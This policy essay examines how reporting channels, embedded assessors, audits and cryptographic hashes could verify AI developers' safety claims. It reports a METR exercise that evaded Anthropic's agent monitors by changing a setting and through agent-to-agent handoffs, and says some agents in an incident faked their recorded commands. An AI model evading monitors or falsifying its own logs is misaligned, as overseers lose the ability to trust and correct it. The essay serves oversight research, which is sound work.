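The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. The order covered most consumer accounts but not enterprise customers.

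OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. OpenAI had offered to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, but later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones, saying that more than 99.99% were irrelevant. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision.

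The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so it contained none of the logs that the preservation order had saved. The order was a reasonable precaution when nobody knew what OpenAI was deleting, but it kept a great many private conversations. A channel investigating one safety test could write a far narrower order.

The other dispute concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. The complaint relied heavily on conversations he had posted online as videos. According to the estate, OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history, so it could not see what ChatGPT had told him in his last days.

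OpenAI took a different position on context when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company. His parents had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. OpenAI responded that they had quoted the conversations selectively in their complaint, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

OpenAI may have had sound reasons in both cases. It was answering a complaint in one and a request for data in the other, and whether an estate has a right to another person's conversations is a hard privacy question, even after that person has died. But a developer that controls the full log can supply the context when doing so helps its own case and leave the other side with fragments when it doesn't. An investigator with the power to demand the whole log would remove that choice.

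### What silence reveals

Economists have argued that a party with good evidence will always produce it (Sanford Grossman, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981; Paul Milgrom, *Good News and Bad News*, 1981). Suppose five developers have safety records that deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. It can stay silent but cannot lie.

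If all five developers stay silent, outsiders assume each one scored the average, 3. The developers that scored 4 and 5 then gain by disclosing their scores. The average among the remaining three is 2, so the developer that scored 3 discloses as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer that scored 2 discloses, and everyone can infer that the silent one scored 1.

The result depends on disclosure being cheap and on everyone knowing that the developer has the evidence. A developer may instead stay silent because the log contains customers' conversations, or a security weakness, or because it never kept the log. Suppose that 40% of reports are true, that every developer at fault stays silent, and that some innocent ones do too. The probability that a silent developer is at fault is then:

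| Innocent developers that stay silent | Probability that a silent developer is at fault |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 90% | 43% |

In the last row, silence barely changes the probability, which was 40% before the investigator asked. If she drew an adverse inference from it, an innocent company would be nearly as likely to be punished as a guilty one.

The channel can change which row applies. If it offers to read the log on the developer's own computer, under a duty of confidentiality and with customers' names removed, the developer has few innocent reasons left to refuse, so a refusal is much more suspicious. A preservation order likewise makes missing logs more suspicious, because an innocent company rarely loses a record it has just been ordered to keep.

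Investigators also have to notice what the developer doesn't provide. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough when others withheld information from them, and that those withholding it took advantage of this. A reporting channel could guard against this mistake by listing the evidence it requested and marking each item as received, refused or lost.

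### Who can produce the proof more cheaply

In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier argue, roughly, that courts should place the burden of proof where it leads the parties to spend the least on producing evidence, given what each side would pay and how often each is right. An accuser who bears the burden spends money when her claim is true, whereas an accused party who bears it spends money when the claim is false.

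Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can retrieve a test log for $5,000, while a reporter would have to spend $100,000 on lawyers and experts to prove the same thing. If one report in ten is true, putting the burden of proof on the developer costs an average of $4,500 per report ($5,000 for each of the 90% that are false), and putting it on the reporter costs $10,000 ($100,000 for each of the 10% that are true). The developer should therefore carry it. If only one report in fifty is true, the averages are $4,900 for the developer and $2,000 for the reporter, so the reporter should carry it. The two costs are equal when about one report in 21 is true.

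This is a strong argument for making developers produce evidence, because an employee without lawful access to a log cannot obtain it with any amount of effort. But it also makes the worry about junk reports more precise. A language model that floods a channel with plausible inventions lowers the share of true reports, and the developer must spend effort answering each false one. The calculation also omits the harm from a mistake, which could be much greater than the burden of a search when the report concerns a weapon or a model that escapes control.

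### Secrets, lawyers, users and speculative demands

Developers worry most about trade secrets. The European Commission's implementing act gives them some protection, but the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify its claims of secrecy document by document, provide a redacted version, and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may assume that the documents contain no secrets. Independent experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission considers whether they have worked for any provider during the previous twelve months.

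These rules deal better with exaggerated claims of secrecy than with the risk of theft. A regulator that holds a copy of a frontier model's weights becomes a target for spies. When reporters asked the Commission in May how it would protect such access, its spokesperson gave no specifics, according to The Decoder. It is usually safest to leave the weights where they are and send the evaluator to them.

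In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that legal privilege protects what a company's employees tell its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A developer can therefore claim privilege over a lawyer's memo about a safety test, but not over the test log. American courts generally don't hold a valid claim of privilege against the party making it, so a channel shouldn't count the memo's absence against the developer. The channel can ask for a list of the withheld documents with their dates and authors, and should be wary if the list includes ordinary engineering records.

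User privacy matters a great deal for reports about what a model told a customer, and much less for reports about safety tests, which developers usually run on prompts that their own staff or contractors wrote. Where logs do contain private conversations, developers can sample them and remove identifying details, as in the New York case. This protects users only partly, because people tell chatbots their names, employers and illnesses in ordinary sentences, where software can miss them.

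The accused company will also object to speculative demands, because a report that an employee can write in an hour may lead to a 50-page demand that keeps its legal department busy for months. Reasonable belief should therefore be enough to open an inquiry, but not to use every investigative power at once. Officials running a channel could begin by asking the company to preserve evidence and answer one narrow question, and widen their demands only if the answer is evasive or contradicts something they know. They need better grounds to go through all of a company's messages than to ask for the date of a test.

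A shortage of staff may limit speculative inquiries more than any rule would. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that it should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office with so few staff is more likely to miss justified requests than to send too many speculative ones.

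### The evaluator's half-remembered screen

Suppose the evaluator reports that the version beside the scores "looked wrong" and can add only the name of the dashboard and the month. A channel with all four powers could proceed like this:

1. On the day the report arrives, it orders the developer to preserve the test logs, version register and drafts for every model released that quarter, so that the order does not point to her team.
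2. It asks for the date and model identifier of each run behind the published scores.
3. If the identifiers do not match the released model, or the company replies only that the results were "representative", it questions the person who ran the tests and the person who compiled the table, separately and under oath.
4. If it still matters whether the released model is more dangerous than the table suggests, evaluators run the tests again on both versions.

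Most cases should end at the second step. The register would show whether the scores came from the released model, so the evaluator's poor memory would not matter.

No existing channel offers her all of these steps. The AI Office could take the second and fourth if the company sells the model in Europe. California's Attorney General could subpoena the records while investigating a misleading safety statement. The FTC could question executives about whether the table deceived customers, but would have little reason to ask whether the model was dangerous.

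Suppose the company refuses to answer the second question, even after the channel offers to read the register on the company's premises. The channel could reasonably conclude that the company cannot support its published table, and require it to withdraw the table or repeat the tests. It should not conclude from silence alone that someone set out to mislead, because a careless team would be almost as likely to refuse as a dishonest one.

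Even if the company obeys every order, it may be unable to supply the answer. The team may have kept its results in a shared file and overwritten the version identifier after each run. New tests could show whether the released model is as safe as the table suggests, but not which version produced the published figures. An outsider could have established that only by seeing the file before the team overwrote the identifier, weeks before the evaluator had anything to report.

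## The case for giving outsiders access to the evidence before anyone complains

An outsider would have needed to work in the building or regularly receive a copy of the file to see that version identifier before the team overwrote it. People who hold this view conclude that outsiders should have access before anyone complains. Even if a record survives until an investigator asks for it, she may not be able to tell whether someone has changed it.

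The agents' logs from the Hugging Face attack had gaps and errors even though no employee is known to have tampered with them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that an estimated 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because their computing environments had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators reviewed, agents had used tricks to make the recorded commands differ from what they had actually done. A preservation order would have kept these false records along with the rest of the transcripts.

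Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident either, which arose much earlier in development.

Routine access also helps protect whistleblowers. If outsiders check test results every month, they can ask about one table without suggesting that anyone has complained.

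### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works for an outside organisation but has access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving assessors the same access as the developer's own risk assessment staff or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. Assessors could test internal systems, interview staff and read documents such as logs, incident reports and board minutes. If they asked for anything else, the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

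Nuclear power is probably the nearest precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American plants since 1978 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). But those inspectors work for a regulator, and a plant cannot make them leave.

METR ran the first trial at an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. Changing one setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from elsewhere, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. The monitors also missed every task that one agent handed to another. Anthropic fixed that bug within a day of hearing about it. METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some of its own staff, though it published more detail in May.

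This is good evidence that an outsider can find faults nobody has complained about. It is weaker evidence about disputes, because Anthropic accepted the findings. METR's public account describes no procedure for what would have happened if Anthropic had not accepted them.

Charnock and colleagues propose an escalation process for assessors' findings. The assessor first takes a finding to a named senior employee, who is accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. If that fails too, the assessor sends a largely unredacted report to a government agency, under conditions the agreement sets in advance. They recommend adopting the internal steps now and leaving the report to government as a later extension, because developers may not agree to it while the arrangement is voluntary.

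An individual assessor may also need to bypass everyone involved, including her own employer, which might not want to lose a client. The paper therefore recommends that agreements include exceptions to confidentiality that let her take reasonably held concerns about serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities. Neither the developer nor her employer could retaliate. These terms would matter a great deal in California, because SB 53 protects a developer's employees and she is not one. Charnock and colleagues concede that it may be hard to define what an assessor is allowed to disclose.

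In the invented case, an assessor could have opened the shared file while it still contained the identifier, but only if she had looked at that table, among many others, in the right week. More plausibly, the evaluator would have mentioned her worry over lunch, and the assessor would have checked the file that afternoon. Charnock and colleagues list such conversations among the risks for developers, since staff may reveal concerns they have not raised with management. But for an employee who only half remembers what she saw on a screen, these conversations may be the greatest benefit of the arrangement.

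But the assessor might not be allowed to see this evidence. The paper's minimum scope covers agent monitoring, agent security controls and alignment. The evaluator's table shows results from tests of dangerous capabilities, which the paper lists only as a possible addition.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving embedded assessors continuing access, desks and company laptops. He wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI that day.

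In the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what assessors could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. The team still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models'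 architecture.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their work.

| Assessor | Developer | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
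| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Early stage; less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Six people for four months; two public reports |
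| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks on site |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge with one assessor. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has started something useful but smaller than Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable, and that OpenAI chooses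 which employees Apollo may talk to. Apollo can suggest names.

Apollo also may not publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a fair rationale, since employees can be wrong and it pushes Apollo to find the record. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell the public so. But when the record is gone, the employee's memory is the only remaining evidence, and OpenAI can block its publication by refusing to attest.

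None of these assessors is assigned to investigate employees' complaints. If the invented company copied Anthropic's tiers, the assessor best placed to question a table about biological weapons would be its equivalent of SecureBio, which needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to assessors. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. If he is right that they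 are afraid, an assessor at OpenAI will learn less from informal conversations with staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Audits on a schedule

An auditor visits, checks the company against some standard, and leaves. This takes fewer people than a permanent presence, so a law can more easily require it of every large developer.

How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditor takes on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company supplies. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline and the second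 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

At the lowest level, the auditor in the invented case would probably compare the published table with a list of test runs the company had prepared. If the team had typed the wrong version into both, the two would match. At the highest level, she would take the identifiers from the machines that ran the tests.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. If a developer's framework promised to test every model it releases, the auditor could object when one went untested, but a promise to test "representative" versions would be much easier to keep.

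Annual visits can also miss evidence. Suppose a company deletes its test logs after 90 days and an auditor visits once a year. If tests are spread evenly over the year, only about a quarter of the year's logs will still exist when the auditor arrives. Quarterly visits would catch almost every log, as would requiring the company to keep each log until the auditor's next visit.

The company also knows when an outside assessor is coming. Charnock and colleagues consider unannounced checks, which inspectors use for nuclear materials and restaurant kitchens. They note that a developer may need time to vet visitors and arrange supervision, so unannounced visits may be easier for assessors who already have a pass.

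AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a public state registry where AI auditors would enrol, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. The registry would help a developer's critics find out who had checked its claims, but enrolling would not give an auditor the right to see the developer's logs.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets a lower standard than Illinois does. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to CNBC, it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and signatories can choose an evaluator instead of an auditor. OpenAI has said its four pilots support its commitments under the accord, but a six-week study of alignment tests is very different from a company audit.

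### A fingerprint for each model

Assessors and auditors can't do much with a log that someone may have edited. A mathematical technique that takes little computing power can solve part of this problem without revealing any secrets to outsiders.

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. With a common method called SHA-256, the word "hello" produces 64 characters that start with 2cf24d, and "Hello" produces 64 that start with 185f8d. The same file always produces the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a model's weights from their hash.

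In the invented case, the company could have used hashes like this:

1. Whenever a test starts, the testing software calculates the hash of the model's weights and writes it in the log.
2. On release day, the company calculates the hash of the released weights and the hash of the complete test log. It sends both to an outsider, such as a regulator, who notes the date.
3. Months later the evaluator makes her report. The channel asks for the log and recalculates its hash. If the result matches the deposit, nobody has changed the log since release.
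4. The channel looks up the weights in the log. The hash there starts with 4b1e, but the deposited hash of the released model starts with 9d07, so the scores came from a different version.

The evaluator's memory would hardly matter, and the outsider would have held nothing worth stealing. If the developer lost the log, it could not later claim that the log had never existed.

A hash cannot show that the original log was accurate. If an agent forges its own transcript, or an engineer makes the software record the wrong hash, the deposit preserves the false record. A hash also cannot show that the public is using the deposited model. A company could deposit one file and run another, so someone would have to check its servers.

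A hash mismatch also doesn't show how much two versions of a model differ. Converting the weights to a more compact format changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. Innocent mismatches could therefore be common, and the company would need to record why each one occurred. A channel that treated every mismatch as proof of deception would produce many false alarms.

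Researchers are working on ways to check what the machines did. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe chips that log traces of their own activity and devices that intercept data passing between chips. They expect that people will be able to get round these technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are the closest to ready. The paper is about treaties between rival states, which need stronger proof than a dispute about one table. In that dispute, an assessor could watch a test start, note the hash and compare it with the log herself.

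### Dependence on the developer

The developer generally chooses the assessor and may also pay for the assessment. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the managers who run the joint business might still prefer a lenient report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work.

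Charnock and colleagues would require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control and refuse payments that depend on their findings. They also suggest rotating assessors, or having colleagues outside the developer review their work. Security rules can hinder such reviews. At Anthropic, METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

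These remedies deal fairly well with bias in a particular assessment, but they do much less about how assessors are selected. A developer can still prefer assessors who have been easy to work with, and an assessor who wants to be invited back knows this. Illinois also leaves the hiring to the developer. A state could remove the problem by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee, but it would need to know enough to choose well.

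A developer can also end a voluntary arrangement. Charnock and colleagues describe exit clauses that would let it stop publication of the findings, though they recommend against giving developers that power. Apollo's main protection is its right to explain publicly what it could and could not examine. METR used a similar right in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which states that, except where noted, the four participating companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers would notice if the next report omitted that statement.

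Publicity makes it embarrassing for a developer to shut an assessor out, but only the law can force the developer to let her back in, through a compulsory audit or the European Commission's power to demand access. An outsider who holds a deposited hash keeps it even after the developer has revoked everyone's access.

### Secrets and the volume of records

Developers fear that assessors will take what they learn to a rival. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site, on company laptops, can be safer than giving assessors access to the model over the internet, where someone might steal the login details. They would also make assessors wait before joining a competitor. Together with limits on what assessors can take away, these measures seem to protect files well, but they are less effective for ideas, which people can remember.

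Some precautions could prevent assessors from hearing about problems. According to Reuters, the negotiators discussed having the developer's employees observe embedded teams. An evaluator will not tell an assessor about a suspicious dashboard while a colleague is watching. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. A developer could allow these interviews and still supervise what assessors do on its computers.

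Nobody can record or read everything. Developers already reserve their strongest monitors for riskier activity because running them on everything would cost too much, and the AI-assisted analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts cost about $400,000. But the records that would settle many disputes are small. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for a million test runs would fit in 32 megabytes. A developer could keep the hash, date and score of every run for years, and the full transcripts for a shorter time.

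Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases assessments on verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims, which is also a sensible basis for deciding what else to keep. Under this approach, a company that publishes a table would keep any evidence that could prove the table wrong.

That still leaves out things nobody would think to write down. If a manager had stopped at the evaluator's desk and told her the old scores were good enough, an assessor in the next room might have missed it. The log would show which version the team tested, but the channel would have only her account and the manager's of what he knew.

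## How often reports are true, and what each kind of mistake costs

Suppose the manager denies having said it. The channel's staff then have to decide whether the evaluator's account justifies an inquiry, with no document to support either person. If they close the report and she was right, people go on relying on the wrong test scores. If they open an inquiry and she was wrong, they have wasted their time and put an innocent manager under suspicion. People who disagree about how high the intake threshold should be often disagree about how likely and how harmful these mistakes are, although they seldom give numbers.

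### When an inquiry is worth opening

The decision depends on five quantities:

- p, the probability that the report is true;
- L, the loss that follows if the channel dismisses a true report;
- K, the cost of an inquiry;
- H, the harm that an inquiry does to an innocent developer and its staff;
- q, the probability that an inquiry into a true report gets the evidence and averts the loss.

Dismissing a report costs pL on average. An inquiry always costs K. It also does harm H if the report is false, and the loss L still happens if the report is true but the inquiry fails. The average cost of opening an inquiry is therefore K + (1 − p)H + p(1 − q)L. This is lower than pL, the cost of dismissal, when

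p > (K + H) / (qL + H).

Suppose L is 100, K is 1 and H is 4, in whatever unit the channel likes. The threshold then depends on q:

| Chance that an inquiry into a true report succeeds (q) | Open an inquiry if the report is at least this likely to be true |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 45% | 10% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 1% | 100% |

A channel that can read the developer's logs should open an inquiry even into a report that is probably false, while one that can only write letters should turn away most of what it receives. In the last row, an inquiry is never worth the effort. Strict screening is sensible for a channel with weak powers, but it doesn't strengthen those powers. The channel's staff could come to believe that reporters bring them weak cases, when the problem is that they have no way to check.

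The value of q depends both on getting the evidence and on somebody acting on it. If a channel has a 90% chance of finding the proof, and there is then a 50% chance that anyone will stop the launch, q is 45%. The second step is a problem for California's emergency office, which has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

The size of the loss matters as much as the channel's powers. If L is 10,000 instead of 100, even a channel with a 10% chance of success should open an inquiry into any report that is more than 0.5% likely to be true. If L is 10, a channel with an 80% chance of success should open one only if the report is at least 42% likely to be true. This supports sorting reports by severity, but anyone can write that a model might kill millions, and an extravagant claim with no detail may well be less likely to be true.

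The threshold is much lower for starting with one narrow question to the developer. If the question costs a tenth as much as a full inquiry, does a tenth of the harm, and settles the matter half the time, the threshold for asking it is about 1%.

### A thousand invented reports

In another invented example, a channel receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are true. 30% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones include documents. If the channel requires documents, it opens inquiries into 30 true reports and 45 false ones. It dismisses the other 925, of which 70 (7.6%) are true.

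Whether the channel should have dismissed the reports depends on its powers. If it has an 80% chance of success, its threshold for opening an inquiry is 6%, and it should have opened one into every report. If it has a 10% chance, the threshold rises to 36%. The documented reports, 40% of which are true, still meet that threshold, but the undocumented ones are far below it.

The total costs, with the same values of L, K and H as before, are:

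| What the channel opens | Total cost if q is 80% | Total cost if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Only reports with documents | 7,855 | 9,955 |
| Every report | 6,600 | 13,600 |

For a weak channel, requiring documents is the best of the three policies, but it lowers costs by less than half a percent compared with closing the office. Better powers would save far more than better screening. If the weak channel had the strong one's powers and opened every report, its costs would fall by a third.

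The channel's records would not distinguish the 70 true reports its staff dismissed from the 855 false ones, so the staff would not see their mistakes. They could report that 40% of the cases they opened concerned true reports, compared with 10% if they had opened everything, and conclude that the document rule works.

Few channels could open 1,000 inquiries. A channel with staff for only 75 should take the documented reports first, because at q = 80% each of those inquiries saves about 29 units on average, compared with about 1.4 for an inquiry into an undocumented report. It should still keep the undocumented reports, since staff may become free later and a preservation request takes little effort.

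That margin of 1.4 is thin. If only 60 of the 1,000 reports were true, 4.5% of the undocumented ones would be true, and even the strong channel should dismiss them. A channel therefore needs a rough estimate of how often reports are true. People might use two kinds of published figures to make one.

### Tips and awards at the SEC

Many people would like to copy the SEC's whistleblower programme for AI. Beri and Baker (2026) note in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the programme received about 24,980 tips in the fiscal year to September 2024, and that 47 people received awards. They cite Platt (2023) for the complaint that only 30 to 50 employees sift these tips. That would be roughly 500 to 830 tips a year each, or two to four every working day.

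The SEC published its latest whistleblower report on 16 November 2026. According to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), the agency awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, up from $60 million the year before. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* gives the number of tips.

| Fiscal year | Tips | People awarded | People awarded per 100 tips |
|---|---|---|---|
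| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | 0.19 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | 0.18 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | 65 | 0.25 |

If only one tip in 500 were true, neither channel in the example should open any reports. But the award rate is a very poor measure of how many tips are true.

The SEC pays only when a tip leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions, so an accurate tip about a small fraud earns nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists other reasons for refusing an award: investigators never received or used the information, the person sent it only after the SEC asked, or the person learned it from somebody else. All of these people could have been telling the truth. One whistleblower whose information saved the staff a great deal of time received no payment that year because the SEC had collected no money by the time of its final order.

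Also, most of the people paid in 2026 did not send their tips that year, because the SEC makes an award after it has investigated, won the case and considered the claim, often several years after the tip. Colleagues can share an award, so the number of people paid can exceed the number of successful cases. In 2025, 48 people received awards from 31 enforcement actions.

The agency's own priorities also affect the rate. According to the National Law Review, it brought 784 enforcement actions in the 2023 fiscal year and 348 in 2026, while tips rose from about 18,000 to 26,000. The drop in actions is unlikely to reflect an equal drop in tipsters' honesty. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of the 2026 fiscal year. A truth rate calculated from those decisions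 would have been zero, but the SEC ended the year having awarded the most people since 2023.

The number of tips is no more reliable. According to the SEC, the same two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025 and over 14,000 in 2024. Without them, the total rose by more than a third, from about 11,000 to 15,000, while the published total rose by 8%. Two people can thus halve the apparent quality of everyone else's reports. A channel should count reporters as well as reports, especially now that whistleblowers' lawyers attribute a surge of tips to AI (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*).

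### Substantiation rates at company hotlines

Figures from company hotlines are much more encouraging. The substantiation rate is the share of closed reports that the company's investigators uphold. NAVEX, the hotline operator whose records Stubben and Welch used, publishes these rates every year. Its 2026 benchmark covers 4,052 customers that received at least ten reports each in 2025, and 2.37 million reports in total (Morrison 2026, *Benchmarking*).

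A release from NAVEX (2025) gave the following rates:

| Region | Privately owned companies | Public companies |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 49% | 42% |
| Europe | 50% | 45% |
| Asia-Pacific | 50% | 47% |
| South America | 67% | 43% |

All of these are above 36%, so a channel that used any of them as its estimate of p would open every report, even if it had hardly any powers. If it used the SEC's award rate instead, it would open none.

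A substantiation rate depends on both how often reports are true and how often investigators can prove the true ones. Suppose investigators uphold 42% of all reports and never uphold a false one. If they can prove nine in ten true reports, about 47% of reports are true. If they can prove only half, 84% are true. The rate alone therefore doesn't show whether most reports are true. If investigators sometimes uphold false reports, the true share could be lower than 42%.

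The figures in the table may not show how often reports are true. Employees of private companies in South America are unlikely to be so much more truthful than employees of public companies there. Private companies may receive complaints that are easier to check, close their cases by a different standard, or have less to fear from admitting fault.

How often reports are upheld also varies widely by subject. In NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026), companies upheld 83% of reports about imminent threats to people, animals or property, and 56% of those about global trade. Only nine of the 24 kinds of report had a rate above 50%. An investigator can confirm that a fire exit is blocked by looking at it, but it is much harder to confirm that a manager knew the test scores came from an old model.

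Companies have tended to uphold named reports somewhat more often than anonymous ones, by roughly ten percentage points in past years. This gap could exist even if both groups are equally honest, because an investigator can ask a named reporter which file she meant. Suppose 60% of both kinds of report are true, and investigators can prove 80% of the true named reports and 60% of the true anonymous ones. They would uphold 48% of the named reports and 36% of the anonymous ones. An inbox that lets the channel question anonymous reporters, like the one at the EU's AI Office, should close some of that gap.

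An AI developer could easily have a low substantiation rate because its inquiries fail to prove true reports. If half of all safety reports were true but the company could prove only one in ten of the true ones, it would uphold 5% of all reports. Its board might conclude that the safety staff were prone to false alarms. Exelon would also have counted the report of sleeping guards as unsubstantiated until the video appeared.

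In the spring of 2026, curl's maintainers confirmed 15–16% of vulnerability reports. That figure is closer to a real truth rate because they could test each claim themselves. If an inquiry had an 80% chance of success, a channel that received reports of that quality should open one into every report. If the chance were 10%, it should open one only when something set a report apart. But outsiders' reports of software flaws are a loose guide to what an AI developer's own staff might report.

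A channel for reports about AI developers could get a better estimate by drawing 50 reports at random from those it was about to dismiss and investigating them properly. In the example of the thousand reports, about four of the 50 would prove true if the investigations found everything. From those four, the staff could estimate that they were dismissing roughly 70 true reports in all, which they could not have learned from the cases they chose to open.

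### Thirty whistleblowers

To study the people who make reports, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent one and a half to three hours researching each case. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Nearly three-quarters are American.

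Of the 30, 17 suffered retaliation and the record was unclear for three more, so Beri and Baker give a range of 57–67%. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, followed by unfair dismissal, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of about half.

Many also doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. This doubt discouraged at least 12 of the 30 people in the sample and did not discourage five. The sources are unclear about the other 13, so the share who were discouraged could be anywhere from 40% to 83%. The share among all people who see wrongdoing could be higher still, because the sample includes only people who spoke up, and those who were sure it was pointless presumably said nothing.

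The sample can't show how often reports are true. Beri and Baker point out that it contains only whistleblowers who succeeded, so it leaves out false reports and true reports that a channel ignored. It also favours famous cases, and anonymous reporters make poor news stories, which probably explains why only four of the 30 had sought anonymity. With only 30 cases, each person accounts for more than three percentage points.

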